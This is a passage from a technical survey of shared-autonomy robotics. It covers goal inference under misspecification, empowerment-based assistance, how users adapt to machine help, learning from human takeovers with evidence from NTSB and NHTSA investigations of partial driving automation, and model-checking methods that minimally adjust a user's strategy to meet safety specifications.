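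*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) established that one common mistake, using the wrong value for λ (the person's consistency), is harmless by the stricter measure because it does not change how the inferred reward ranks strategies. A wrong λ can still make the machine too confident about the person's current goal.

### Detecting that no known goal fits

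A belief over goals can't show that the true goal is missing, because the machine rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If the user's path has a probability of 0.001 under goal A and 0.00001 under goal B, neither goal explains the path well, but A still gets 99% after rescaling.

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) address this in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* by estimating λ afresh from the person's input. They call this estimate the robot's situational confidence. If the input looks almost random under even the best explanation on the robot's list, the list probably lacks what the person cares about.

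Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. When they were told to avoid a laptop, which the robot could take into account, it had high confidence in the right explanation for ten of the 12 demonstrations. When they kept the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no way to represent, it had low confidence in every explanation. But from a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot became confident that the person was trying to avoid the laptop.

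In a second study, 12 people corrected the robot arm by pushing it as it moved. The new method learned significantly fewer wrong lessons than a method with a fixed λ when the robot could not represent what people were correcting. When it could, the two methods did not differ significantly.

Zurek and colleagues use the same idea to decide when to give control back. Leaving out a small correction term, they estimate

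λ = t · k / (2 × wasted cost),

where t is the number of steps so far and k is the number of values in each command. The wasted cost is the cost so far, plus the lowest cost of finishing from here, minus the lowest cost of the whole task from the start. The human weight is then b = min(1, 1/λ). After ten steps with three values per command, a wasted cost of 3 gives λ = 5, so the person has 20% of the control. A wasted cost of 30 gives λ = 0.5, and the person steers alone.

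Eleven people tested CASA by controlling a simulated arm with a keyboard. When the goal was on the list, CASA helped about as much as ordinary blending. When the goal or skill was missing, people made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys with CASA than with ordinary blending, and did about as well as with no help. Each participant then demonstrated a missing task five times, and the robot learned a cost function for it. After that, CASA reduced the effort of reaching the new goal, but not the error.

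CASA can mistake a new task for an old one, as it did in the comparison with SARI. It can also make the opposite mistake. Zurek and colleagues warn that a very erratic operator with a familiar goal can look like someone attempting a new task. CASA would then withdraw its help from a person who may need it the most. Bobu and colleagues add that the method can't distinguish a missing goal from a wrong model of how people choose. A more flexible list also makes detection harder, because some item on it will fit almost any single demonstration.

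### Learning the person's false beliefs

If the problem is that the person misunderstands the device, engineers can try to learn that misunderstanding. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) models a person as acting sensibly given their own beliefs about how actions change the state. Hong and colleagues report that learning these beliefs explicitly made the inferred rewards more accurate.

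Suppose a wheelchair user believes that each button push turns the chair 30 degrees, when it really turns it 45. To face a door at 90 degrees, they push three times and end up at 135. A machine that assumes the user knows how the chair turns will infer that they wanted to face 135 degrees. If it has learned the user's belief, it can infer that they wanted 90 and correct the turn.

Three pushes could equally come from someone who understands the chair and wants to face 135 degrees. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that one set of data and a preference for simple explanations aren't enough to recover both a person's rewards and how they choose. Engineers can address this by recording some tasks in which they already know the goal. If the user says "the door" before pushing three times, engineers can see the mistake about the turn. This only works while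 the user's belief stays the same, and practice with the chair may well correct it.

### Helping without inferring a goal

A machine can also help by giving the person more options, without working out what they want. In *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), the assistant gets a reward for increasing the person's empowerment, a measure of how much their actions can influence where they end up. Formally, it is

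empowerment(s) = max I(A; S_T | s),

where A is a sequence of T actions starting in state s, S_T is the final state, and I measures how much information the actions give about that final state. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If outcomes are certain, empowerment is simply the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. Someone boxed in on all sides has an empowerment of ln 1 = 0, and if moving a block lets them reach eight positions, it rises to ln 8, or about 2.1. Opening a second door to the same room adds nothing.

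Du and colleagues compared this with goal inference in a simulated grid. Heavy blocks trapped a simulated person, and a robot could move them. The person succeeded in the following share of 100 trials:

| How the robot decided | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, including the true one | 100% | 100% |
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, without the true one | 92% | 55% |
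| Inferred the goal from every square in the grid | 90% | 50% |
| Increased empowerment | 100% | 100% |

Goal inference failed when the robot put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block and gave no further clues, so the robot never corrected its mistake. Empowerment avoided this failure, but successful journeys from the centre averaged 4.8 steps, compared with 2.6 when the robot inferred the goal from the right pair. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, since a robot that switched to empowerment would move the block off the goal.

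The method still needs a model of what the person can do. In the grid, the robot assumed the person could step into any free neighbouring square. If a real user couldn't, the robot might clear paths they can't use.

Exact empowerment takes too long to compute for most real devices. In a study with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, Du and colleagues instead simulated ten random continuations from each state and measured how widely the final positions varied. People landed successfully 33% of the time with an assistant trained with this measure as a bonus, compared with 17% for the same kind of assistant without the bonus. Participants also agreed more strongly that the assistant with the bonus made parts of the task easier.

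From the bonus, the assistant mostly learned to slow and steady the lander, which is useful for nearly any landing but might matter less for a robot arm that is already stable. Some participants noticed that the extra stability reduced their control over the side thrusters. If the bonus had too much weight, the assistant overrode the player and kept the lander hovering.

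## How do people change when a machine shares control?

Engineers usually record people steering alone, then use the learned strategy to predict how they will steer with help. But help changes how the device responds, so people adjust their commands. A strategy that describes a user accurately on the day of the recording can be inaccurate a month later. Srivastava, Bıyık and colleagues (2022) point out in *Assistive Teaching of Motor Control Tasks to Humans* that research on shared autonomy generally treats the person's strategy as fixed.

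### How users adapt

Some users learn how the device really works. The wheelchair user at first expects each button push to turn the chair 30 degrees, but it actually turns 45. If their estimate moves halfway towards what they observe each time the chair turns, it rises to 37.5 degrees after one push and to about 41 after two, and soon they push twice to face a door at 90 degrees. A machine that still assumes they expect 30 degrees per push treats two pushes as a request for 60 degrees and turns the chair too little, so the correction that helped at first now causes the error.

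The same correction can also prevent learning. If the machine converts three pushes into a 90-degree turn, the user sees the chair turn 30 degrees per push, as expected, and keeps the false belief. The first time the assistance fails, they will overshoot the door by 45 degrees.

Srivastava and colleagues warn that people can come to depend on assistance in this way, and propose teaching them instead. Their software divides an expert's movements into short skills, finds the ones a student struggles with and builds drills from them. They tested it on parking a simulated car with an awkward joystick and on writing Balinese characters. Practising skills improved performance by about 40% compared with practising whole movements, and drills tailored to each student added up to 25% more. But teaching can't replace assistance for someone whose difficulty comes from a tremor rather than inexperience.

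Other users give fewer commands. Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction*, describe an early version of SARI, the method that learns to help with repeated tasks. They warn that users may let go of the joystick once they are confident that the robot has recognised the task, and they acknowledge that their method doesn't account for this. One of their participants said that by the end the robot kept moving the right way without any input. The designers wanted to reduce users' effort, but this becomes over-reliance when a person depends on the machine in situations it can't handle.

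People also push against help they don't want. Suppose a user wants a robot arm to move left at 4 cm per second, but the machine commands 2 cm per second to the right, and the two commands are weighted equally. The user has to command 10 cm per second to the left, because 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 4. An engineer who takes that command as the user's preferred speed will overestimate it by a factor of 2.5. If the machine then switches to 2 cm per second to the left, the arm speeds up to 6 cm per second until the user eases off.

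### Modelling how a person learns

One response is to model the change itself. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, give the person an internal model, m, which changes with experience. It might be the person's estimate of the robot's inertia, their current goal or their preferences about how to move. The learning rule is a function f:

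m_(t+1) = f(m_0, states up to t + 1, the person's commands up to t).

Nobody can observe m directly, so Tian and colleagues infer it from the commands people give. They assume that people choose commands by noisy rationality, given their current m, and look for the f and the starting value m_0 that make the recorded commands most probable. In the wheelchair example, a user who pushes three times on Monday and twice on Friday for the same door has probably revised their estimate of the turn.

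The calculation is hard because every change in m creates a new planning problem. To make it manageable, Tian and colleagues assume that the device responds linearly to commands and that costs are quadratic, which gives a formula for the best command. They represent f with a transformer, a kind of neural network for sequences, so they don't have to assume that people learn by Bayes' rule or any other particular rule.

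The robot can then plan with m as part of the state of an MDP, choosing actions for their effect on the person's understanding as well as on the device. Exaggerating can then be worthwhile. If the robot turns the wheelchair 60 degrees on the first push, the user who moves halfway towards what they observe goes from 30 to the correct 45 in one step. But a user who moves 80% of the way overshoots to 54, so the robot needs to know how this person learns in order to teach them well.

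Tian and colleagues first tested the method on simulated learners, whose internal models they could check. The learners had to keep a lunar lander upright or steer a robot arm with a faulty motor. The researchers learned f from 50 demonstrations in each environment. During these demonstrations, the robot intervened at random to show how the learners responded to different experiences. A robot that planned with the learned f corrected the learners' misunderstandings much faster than practice alone or random interventions did, and about as fast as a robot that had the true learning rule. In three of the four combinations of device and learner, it stopped intervening once the learner understood the device. In the fourth, the learner ignored small errors, so the robot kept intervening.

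In another simulation, the person wanted to put an object in one of three trays and hadn't noticed that only one had room. A robot that accounted for learning pushed firmly at the start, and the person switched trays and needed little further help. A robot that assumed a fixed goal pushed too weakly to change the person's choice and eventually just carried out their commands. Both robots had correct information about the best tray. If that information were wrong, pushing firmly at the start would lead the person to a worse choice.

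For the human study, 12 people provided training data by learning to steer a real robot arm without help, using finger movements in front of a webcam. Ten other people then guided the arm around a diamond of four points. The researchers programmed two versions of the arm that drifted in different directions. Each participant had teaching with one version but not the other, and did three runs of about a minute with each. The teaching robot exaggerated the drift at first. Participants' commands were significantly closer to the best possible ones with teaching, but they didn't feel that they had improved more or understood the robot better.

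All ten participants had technical backgrounds. The robot had half the control throughout the teaching runs, so the study doesn't show whether people steered better once the teaching stopped. The study also used one average learning rule for everyone. Tian and colleagues add that if someone has a bias the model leaves out, such as short-sightedness, the network will represent it as a false belief about the device, and the robot may then influence the person in unintended ways.

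### Recordings made while the help is on

Engineers need new recordings as a user changes, but once the assistance is in daily use, most recordings include the machine's actions as well as the user's.

Suppose that in a certain state the user would go left 40% of the time and the machine 90%. If their choices are weighted equally, the device goes left 65% of the time. An engineer who has a log of only the device's actions, and treats it as a demonstration by the user, will conclude that the user prefers left, when the user prefers right.

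If the engineer knows the machine's strategy and the human weight b, the mixing formula can be reversed:

σ_H = (σ_C − (1 − b) · σ_M) / b.

Here this gives (0.65 − 0.45) / 0.5 = 0.4, the right answer. But dividing by b also magnifies the random error in the log. With 100 recorded visits to the state, the results are:

| Human weight b | Device goes left | Standard error of the recovered 40% |
|---|---|---|
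| 0.9 | 45% | 6 points |
| 0.5 | 65% | 10 points |
| 0.1 | 85% | 36 points |

The more the machine does, the less the log reveals about the person. Recording the joystick separately from the device's movement avoids this calculation.

However, the joystick record doesn't show how the user would steer alone, because the user was responding to the robot's help. Suppose a SARI user moves the arm at 10 cm per second in three early recordings, then lets go of the joystick in three later ones because the robot is doing well. If engineers train on all six as equal demonstrations, the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, 5 cm per second, so the robot would slow down on a task it already did well.

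A more accurate model would predict the person's command from both the state and the machine's current action. It could then distinguish letting go of the joystick while the arm is moving towards the cup from letting go while the arm is still. This takes much more data, because the recordings have to cover each machine action in each state. The machine also tends to do the same thing in the same state, so the recordings may never show how the person would react to anything else. Varying the help at random, as Tian and colleagues did in simulation, would fill these gaps, but few people would want that in a real wheelchair. Occasional runs without help, in a safe place, are more practical.

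### Learning from takeovers

When the machine does most of the steering, the person's corrections are especially useful because the person makes them where the machine goes wrong. DAgger, a 2011 method in which an expert labels the states that a learned strategy reaches, was a step towards using such corrections. But the expert often has to give commands without feeling their effect, and people steer poorly that way. In 2019 Michael Kelly and colleagues proposed HG-DAgger, a human-gated version in which the person watches the machine, takes over completely when it heads into danger, and hands back control once the device is safe. Only the commands from the takeover become new training data.

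Jonathan Spencer and colleagues showed in 2020 that the timing of takeovers is also informative. Their method treats the machine's actions just before a takeover as bad and its uninterrupted actions as good enough.

By 2025, corrections were a standard part of training for robot arms. In HIL-SERL, by Jianlan Luo, Charles Xu and colleagues, a person steps in while a robot practises by trial and error. In one to two and a half hours, the robot learned to do tasks such as fitting parts into a computer motherboard almost perfectly. The company Physical Intelligence trained its vision-language-action model, π*0.6, on demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and operators' corrections. This more than doubled the work the robot completed per hour on some of its hardest tasks. The training procedure labels every human correction as a good action.

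That label is reasonable for skilled operators but not for everyone. According to Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026), a Tesla crashed into a home and killed a woman after its driver pressed the accelerator all the way down. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the driver had overridden the car's software. Training that treated every override as a correction would teach the system to accelerate in that situation.

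A sensible takeover shows that the person judged the machine's course bad enough to interrupt, and it shows one way to recover, but it still doesn't show when the mistake began. If a driver at 30 metres per second takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels 45 metres between the first sign of trouble and the takeover. Someone labelling the data carelessly would mark those 45 metres as acceptable driving.

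Silence is harder to interpret. Suppose the machine makes a mistake in 10% of situations, and an attentive person takes over in 80% of those cases and in 5% of the others. A person who isn't watching never takes over. When nobody takes over, Bayes' rule gives:

| How often the person is watching | Chance that the machine made a mistake anyway |
|---|---|
| Always | 2.3% |
| Half the time | 6.4% |
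| Never | 10% |

An engineer who assumes a person is always paying attention when they are paying none will estimate a mistake rate less than a quarter of the real one. The problem is likely to grow as the machine improves, because people see fewer mistakes and have less reason to watch. A person may also leave a mistake uncorrected because they expect the machine to correct itself, can't reach the controls in time, or don't mind a small error.

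### What drivers do when the car steers

Cars provide the largest body of evidence about people supervising a machine. In partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, while the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. Ford's version, BlueCruise, allows hands-free driving on certain highways. Dnistran reports in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* that its users have covered a billion miles hands-free. Tesla describes recent versions of its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software as a neural network trained on millions of video clips. Such clips can show how people drive, but not how well they supervise a car that drives itself.

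The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, examined two fatal 2024 crashes of Ford cars using BlueCruise. In both, the car ran into stationary vehicles at night at more than 70 miles per hour, and neither the car nor the driver braked or steered.

In the first crash, in San Antonio, a camera was tracking the driver's gaze. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports that he looked at the road for a total of one second in the last five, in three glances of at most 0.4 seconds each. The car travelled about 167 metres in those five seconds. He looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The car had warned him twice, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. But the software classed him as attentive in the final five seconds, because it gave a warning only after five continuous seconds of looking away,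 and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count.

In the second crash, in Philadelphia, the camera system recorded the driver as looking ahead for the last five seconds. She was probably looking at a phone. An image showed her holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel, and when investigators had someone look at a phone held there in a similar car, the software recorded that person as looking at the road. The driver was also going 72 miles per hour in a 45 zone, and the NTSB included alcohol impairment in the probable cause. This crash is therefore weaker evidence about automation than the first, although the NTSB concluded that over-reliance contributed to both.

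Unfamiliarity with the system wasn't a factor in either crash. The NTSB describes how drivers learn from experience that the car can handle, say, a straight road with little traffic, and then stop paying attention there. Someone who has watched the car slow correctly behind 98 other vehicles might reasonably put the chance of failure next time at about 1%. But that estimate is unreliable if those vehicles were moving and the next one is stationary. The NTSB judged that the Fords' collision-avoidance systems probably couldn't handle a stationary vehicle when travelling at highway speed at night.

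The NTSB cites several studies of ordinary driving with similar results, in which drivers using partial automation looked away from the road for longer, or used their phones and other devices more, than when driving manually. In one study, drivers whose cars required hands on the wheel received a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average. Before an earlier fatal crash in Williston, Florida, a Tesla detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds out of 37 minutes of automated driving.

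Watching the road doesn't guarantee that a driver will take over when needed, either. In a test-track experiment that Trent Victor and colleagues published in 2018, 76 people supervised a very reliable automated car for about half an hour before it met an obstacle that it did not avoid. Twenty-one of them crashed while looking at the obstacle. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but many expected the car to react. Anyone learning from takeovers therefore can't use gaze data to establish that drivers who didn't take over approved of what the car was doing.

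None of this measures the overall effect on safety. Crash investigations begin with cases that went wrong, and a billion miles of use will also include many cases in which the car helped. The best comparison the NTSB cites, a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, did not find a lower crash rate in Nissan and BMW cars with partial automation than in similar cars with only warnings and automatic braking. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so the result may not apply to newer systems.

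Designers can respond by monitoring drivers more strictly. Euro NCAP, the European car-testing programme, gives its top ratings only to cars that detect when a driver has looked away for a total of ten seconds within a 30-second period. The driver has to look at the road for two seconds to restart the count. Designers can also keep the driver involved in the steering. The NTSB cites research by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura on systems that yield to a lighter touch on the wheel. The car holds its lane less precisely, but drivers remain more engaged, partly because they can feel that the automation is imperfect. This approach works only when drivers keep their hands on the wheel.

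### Where the regulators' cases stand

In March 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended that every new US car with partial automation warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up, and distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone. The NTSB can only recommend such rules. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can impose them, has not yet set a performance standard for driver monitoring. The European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026.

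NHTSA has also been investigating whether Tesla's software gives drivers a fair chance to take over. One case, opened in October 2024, concerns glare, fog and other conditions that reduce what the cameras can see. NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026 (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). The case covers about 3.2 million cars, and this stage often comes before a decision on a recall (CarPro, *Feds Upgrade Probe Of Tesla Self-Driving System*, 2026). In nine crashes, one of them fatal, NHTSA found that the software gave no alert about poor visibility or gave one only just before impact. On 2 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) asked Tesla for more information on whether drivers get enough time to respond.

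The other case, opened in October 2025, concerns traffic violations such as running red lights. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Faces Another Federal Safety Probe* (2025) reports that it covers 58 incidents and about 2.9 million cars. According to TribLive, the incidents include 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In December 2025, NHTSA (2025) asked Tesla for information about the warnings drivers receive. Neither request is a finding that the software is defective. But NHTSA notes that in some of the reported incidents, the car moved into an oncoming lane with so little notice that even an attentive driver might not have had time to intervene.

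## What can be proved about the person and the machine together?

User studies can show that assistance helps, but they are a slow way to show that crashes are rare. To be 95% confident that a wheelchair crashes on fewer than 1 in 100 journeys, engineers would have to record 299 independent journeys without a crash, and start again whenever they changed the assistance. Probabilistic model checking replaces these journeys with a calculation. As *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) explains, a program called a model checker takes a Markov model and a specification and decides whether the model satisfies the specification. It can also compute the relevant probability or expected cost.

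The checker gives every state s an unknown risk r(s), the probability of eventually reaching a bad state from there. The risk is 1 in a bad state and 0 in any state from which the device can't reach one. Everywhere else, a fixed strategy σ gives

r(s) = Σ_α σ(s, α) · Σ_s′ P(s, α, s′) · r(s′),

so the risk in one state is an average of the risks in the states that may follow. There is one equation for each state, and the checker solves them all together. In the five-state example, where the device starts in s0 and must avoid s2, a user who picks actions at random has r(s1) = 0.5 and r(s0) = 0.25.

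If the checker uses the largest value over the actions instead of the average, it gets the risk of the worst possible strategy, 0.36. The smallest value gives the risk of the best strategy, 0.16. The limit of 0.21 lies between them, and the random user's risk is above it, so the machine has to change what the device does.

### The smallest change that makes the pair safe

Jansen and colleagues ask how small that change can be. They start with an MDP, a specification, a learned human strategy σ_H that violates it, and a human weight b(s) for every state. The task is to find an assistance strategy σ_M whose mixture with σ_H, the combined strategy σ_C, meets the specification and stays as close as possible to σ_H. They measure closeness by the largest change to any probability:

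change = max over all s and α of |σ_C(s, α) − σ_H(s, α)|.

If the user would go left at a doorway 80% of the time and the combined strategy does so 75% of the time, the change there is 0.05. Without the requirement to stay close to the user's strategy, the machine could always favour the safest route, regardless of the user's habits.

The five-state example is small enough to solve by hand. Let p be the combined probability of the riskier action in each state, which is a in s0 and c in s1. The user picks each of these half the time. The device moves from s0 to s1 with probability 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), or 0.4 + 0.2p, and from s1 to s2 with the same probability. The specification therefore requires

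(0.4 + 0.2p)² ≤ 0.21,

which gives p ≤ 0.291. The user's 0.5 has to fall by 0.209 in both states. An even split is best, because if one probability fell by less, the other would have to fall by more. Leaving the first choice alone, for example, would force the probability of c down to 0.1, a change of 0.4.

The mixing formula then gives the machine's own strategy. If the machine picks the riskier action with probability m, then p = 0.5b + (1 − b)m, so

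m = (0.291 − 0.5b) / (1 − b).

| Human weight b | Machine's probability of a and of c | Combined probability | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | No solution | 0.30 at best | 0.212 at best |

The combined strategy is the same in the first four rows. A machine with less weight has to favour the safe actions more strongly to get the same result. Once b exceeds about 0.58, the risk stays too high even if the machine never picks a or c.

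The same reasoning limits the human weight b(s) in any state s. Because the machine's probabilities can't be negative, b(s) can't exceed the smallest value of σ_C(s, α)/σ_H(s, α) over the actions the user might take. A tiny change to the user's strategy can therefore remove all of the user's control in a state. Suppose a wheelchair user steers towards an obstacle 3% of the time in some state, and the combined strategy never does. The change is only 0.03, but the ratio is 0, so the machine has to take over completely in that state.

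### Computing it for a larger model

Jansen and colleagues first write the problem as a single optimisation program. Its unknowns are the assistance strategy, the combined strategy and the risk in every state. It minimises the change under three constraints: the combined strategy must follow the mixing formula, the risks must satisfy the equations above with σ_C in place of σ, and the risk in the initial state must not exceed the limit. They prove that the program is sound and complete, which means that its best solution solves the original problem, and that if it has no solution, no assistance strategy can meet the specification with the given human weights. Designers can also let the program choose the weights. If there is still no solution, no strategy of any kind meets the specification, because the program's options include setting every weight to 0, which removes the user's influence.

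The risk equations make the program hard to solve reliably because they multiply one unknown, σ_C, by another, r. This product gave the square in the five-state example. Jansen and colleagues could use the program only on very small examples. They say that the products disappear if every requirement is a limit on expected cost. However, their printed cost formula omits the action probabilities that should multiply the future costs, and restoring them brings the products back.

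Larger models are handled with a greedy repair. The user's strategy turns the MDP into a Markov chain. The algorithm adjusts the chain's probabilities a little at a time, within the range that the device's actions allow, and runs the model checker along the way until the specification holds. It then treats the checker's final risks as fixed numbers, which removes the products and leaves a linear program that standard software solves quickly.

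The result is safe, but the change may be larger than necessary. In the five-state example, the steps from s0 to s1 and from s1 to s2 each have probability 0.5. A greedy repair might leave the first at 0.5 and lower the second to 0.42, which brings the risk to 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.21, as required. But to get 0.42, the device can choose c only 10% of the time, so the change is 0.4, almost twice the minimum. The linear program can't reduce this change, because the fixed risks already determine both probabilities. The greedy method therefore gives an upper limit on the smallest change.

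Cubuktepe and colleagues found a way to compute the smallest change itself. Instead of asking how likely each action is, they ask how often the device takes it. The occupancy measure x(s, α) is the expected number of times the device takes action α in state s during a journey. The device has to leave each state as often as it enters it, so

Σ_α x(s, α) = start(s) + Σ_s′ Σ_α P(s′, α, s) · x(s′, α),

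where start(s) is 1 for the initial state and 0 for the others. The probability of reaching a final state is the expected number of arrivals there. All of this is linear in x. In the repaired example, the device takes c an average of 0.133 times per journey and d 0.325 times, so it reaches s2 with probability 0.6 × 0.133 + 0.4 × 0.325 = 0.21. Dividing x(s, α) by the total for the state gives back the strategy.

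Writing x(s) for that total, the requirement that no probability changes by more than δ becomes

|x(s, α) − σ_H(s, α) · x(s)| ≤ δ · x(s).

There is still a product of two unknowns, δ and x(s), but it disappears once δ has a definite value. The algorithm therefore guesses δ, uses a linear program to check whether a safe strategy exists within that distance, and halves the remaining range according to the answer. This procedure is called bisection. In the five-state example it goes as follows:

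| Trial | Largest change allowed | Lowest possible risk | At most 0.21? | The answer lies between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.160 | Yes | 0 and 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.203 | Yes | 0 and 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.226 | No | 0.125 and 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.188 | 0.214 | No | 0.188 and 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.219 | 0.208 | Yes | 0.188 and 0.219 |
| 6 | 0.203 | 0.211 | No | 0.203 and 0.219 |

Cubuktepe and colleagues prove that if a safe strategy exists, the method finds the smallest possible change, to within a tolerance the engineer picks. Ten trials are enough for a tolerance of 0.001. The computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the model.

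This program does not contain the human weights. Cubuktepe and colleagues first find the combined strategy, then derive the assistance strategy from the mixing formula. If the designers have already fixed too high a weight for some state, the formula gives the machine a negative probability there. Engineers could prevent this by adding the constraint x(s, α) ≥ b(s) · σ_H(s, α) · x(s), which is also linear.

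Some tasks, such as a patrol that has to visit three places in order, also depend on what the device has already done. Cubuktepe and colleagues write these requirements in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Software translates the formula into a small automaton that tracks progress, and the MDP is expanded so that each state records the device's position and the automaton's state. The same calculation then runs on this larger MDP.

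Designers can define the smallest change in different ways. If they take the maximum over all states, a change in a corner the chair rarely visits counts as much as one at the user's front door. Cubuktepe and colleagues suggest comparing occupancy measures instead, which keeps the combined strategy closest to the user's in the states the device visits most.

### The wheelchair and drone studies

Five people steered a simulated wheelchair across a grid to a target cell while avoiding a moving obstacle. The smallest version, an 8 × 8 grid with one obstacle, has 2,304 states. A move goes in the chosen direction with probability 0.7 and veers to each side with probability 0.15. The researchers learned each participant's strategy from features such as the distances to the obstacle and the target. They gave the person's input a low weight in states where the learned strategy was likely to fail.

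The specification required the chair to reach the target without a crash with probability at least 0.7. For one participant, Jansen and colleagues report these probabilities:

| Strategy | Probability of reaching the target safely |
|---|---|
| Learned human strategy | 0.546 |
| Assistance strategy | 0.906 |
| Combined strategy | 0.747 |

The same participant then drove with the assistance on, and the assistance mostly corrected the participant's deliberately bad choices. When Jansen and colleagues simulated the combined strategy, it avoided crashes about 70% of the time. This result supports the calculation, but the simulation used the learned strategy in place of the participant, and the paper gives no success rate for the participant's assisted runs. The requirement is also lenient, since a chair that meets it could still fail on three journeys in ten.

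The text of the 2016 paper gives the largest change as 0.27, while its results table gives 0.15 for a grid of the same size. The 2019 paper also gives 0.15 for the greedy repair, and 0.03 for bisection. The difference between the two methods widened on larger grids:

| Grid | States | Change, greedy repair | Change, bisection | Time, greedy repair | Time, bisection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 2,304 | 0.145 | 0.031 | 14 s | 31 s |
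| 10 × 10 | 3,600 | 0.231 | 0.042 | 24 s | 45 s |
| 12 × 12 | 14,400 | 0.339 | 0.050 | 251 s | 452 s |
| 20 × 20 | 40,000 | 0.373 | 0.048 | 913 s | 1,682 s |

Bisection took about twice as long, but engineers do this calculation before anyone drives, so the smaller change is usually worth the wait.

The number of states is a more serious problem, because it grows with each moving obstacle and a real living room may contain several people and a dog. In 2016, adding a second moving obstacle to the 8 × 8 grid raised the number of states from 2,304 to 82,944, with 5.3 million transitions, and the computer ran out of memory. Each added obstacle multiplies the number of states by 36, so a third would bring it to about 3 million.

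In the drone study, three people directed a simulated drone that had to patrol three regions in order while avoiding restricted zones and two enemy drones. The model had 15,625 states. On its own, a learned human strategy succeeded about half the time. To reach a success probability of 0.7, the greedy repair changed the strategy by up to 0.418, compared with 0.038 for bisection. When Cubuktepe and colleagues raised the requirement to 0.9, the greedy repair had found no solution after an hour, while bisection found one in 13 minutes that changed the strategy by 0.093.

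They also limited the expected time to reach the next region. The smallest changes that met both requirements were:

| Limit on expected time | Success probability at least 0.7 | Success probability at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 steps | 0.054 | 0.100 |
| 40 steps | 0.126 | 0.163 |
| 20 steps | 0.380 | 0.598 |

A change of 0.598 could turn an action that the operator picks 70% of the time into one that the drone takes only 10% of the time. The operator's weight in that state could then be at most about 0.15. The method still finds the smallest change, but under limits this tight the operator would have little influence on what the drone does.

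These drone figures were calculated from learned strategies, and the paper reports no flights in which participants used the resulting assistance. Neither paper reports how much control people felt they had. A small change in probabilities is a reasonable stand-in for that feeling, but nobody has shown that users notice the difference between 0.15 and 0.03.

### Models of an operator's attention and skill

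Other researchers had already combined formal specifications with a model of the person, but they usually modeled how well an operator performs instead of learning which commands the operator gives. *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (Fu and Topcu, 2014) studies a device whose control switches between a machine and a human operator. It uses one MDP for the device under machine control, another for the device under operator control, and a third for the operator's attention. The operator can take over only when attentive. The machine can request the operator's attention, but the request may fail, and the model penalizes attention.

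In their example, a robot arm puts objects into a box. By itself, it succeeds with 85% of small objects and 50% of large ones. When a person operates it, it succeeds with 95% of small objects and 75% of large ones. Suppose there is one object of each kind and the arm gets one attempt at each. Alone, it boxes both with probability 0.425. If the operator can help only once, handling the small object raises this to 0.475 and handling the large one raises it to about 0.64. The plan should therefore have the operator handle the large object.

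Fu and Topcu look for Pareto-efficient plans, meaning plans for which any reduction in the operator's effort would also reduce the probability of meeting the specification. Designers then choose among these plans according to how much they value low effort and a high probability of success. The usual method, maximising a weighted sum of the two goals, can miss some efficient plans, so Fu and Topcu combine the goals in a different way that can find them all.

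The plan also chooses the operator's actions. In the model, the operator can fail at an action but can't prefer a different one. This may suit a trained worker following a procedure, but not a wheelchair user who decides where to go.

*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a related 2015 example by Feng and colleagues. A drone flies itself over a road network with six observation points while a person steers its sensors to photograph targets. The chance of a good picture depends on the operator's proficiency, workload and fatigue. The aim is to find the best route for a given mission, such as watching the network with the least fuel, and to see how the operator's imperfections change that route.

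A later version, in *Playing Against Fair Adversaries in Stochastic Games with Total Rewards* (2021), treats the operator as an opponent in a game. The operator can keep the drone circling over one point to try for a better picture. A completely hostile operator could do this forever, and then no route would complete the mission. The paper therefore assumes a "fair" operator, who may delay the drone for a long time but eventually lets it move on. This assumption is much weaker than a learned strategy because it assigns no probabilities to the operator's choices.

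### Correcting a strategy learned from demonstrations

Jansen and Cubuktepe learn the human strategy first and check for safety afterwards. Zhou and Li (2017), in *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, run the model checker during learning instead. They want the machine to learn from demonstrations to perform a task as an expert does, while keeping risk within a limit.

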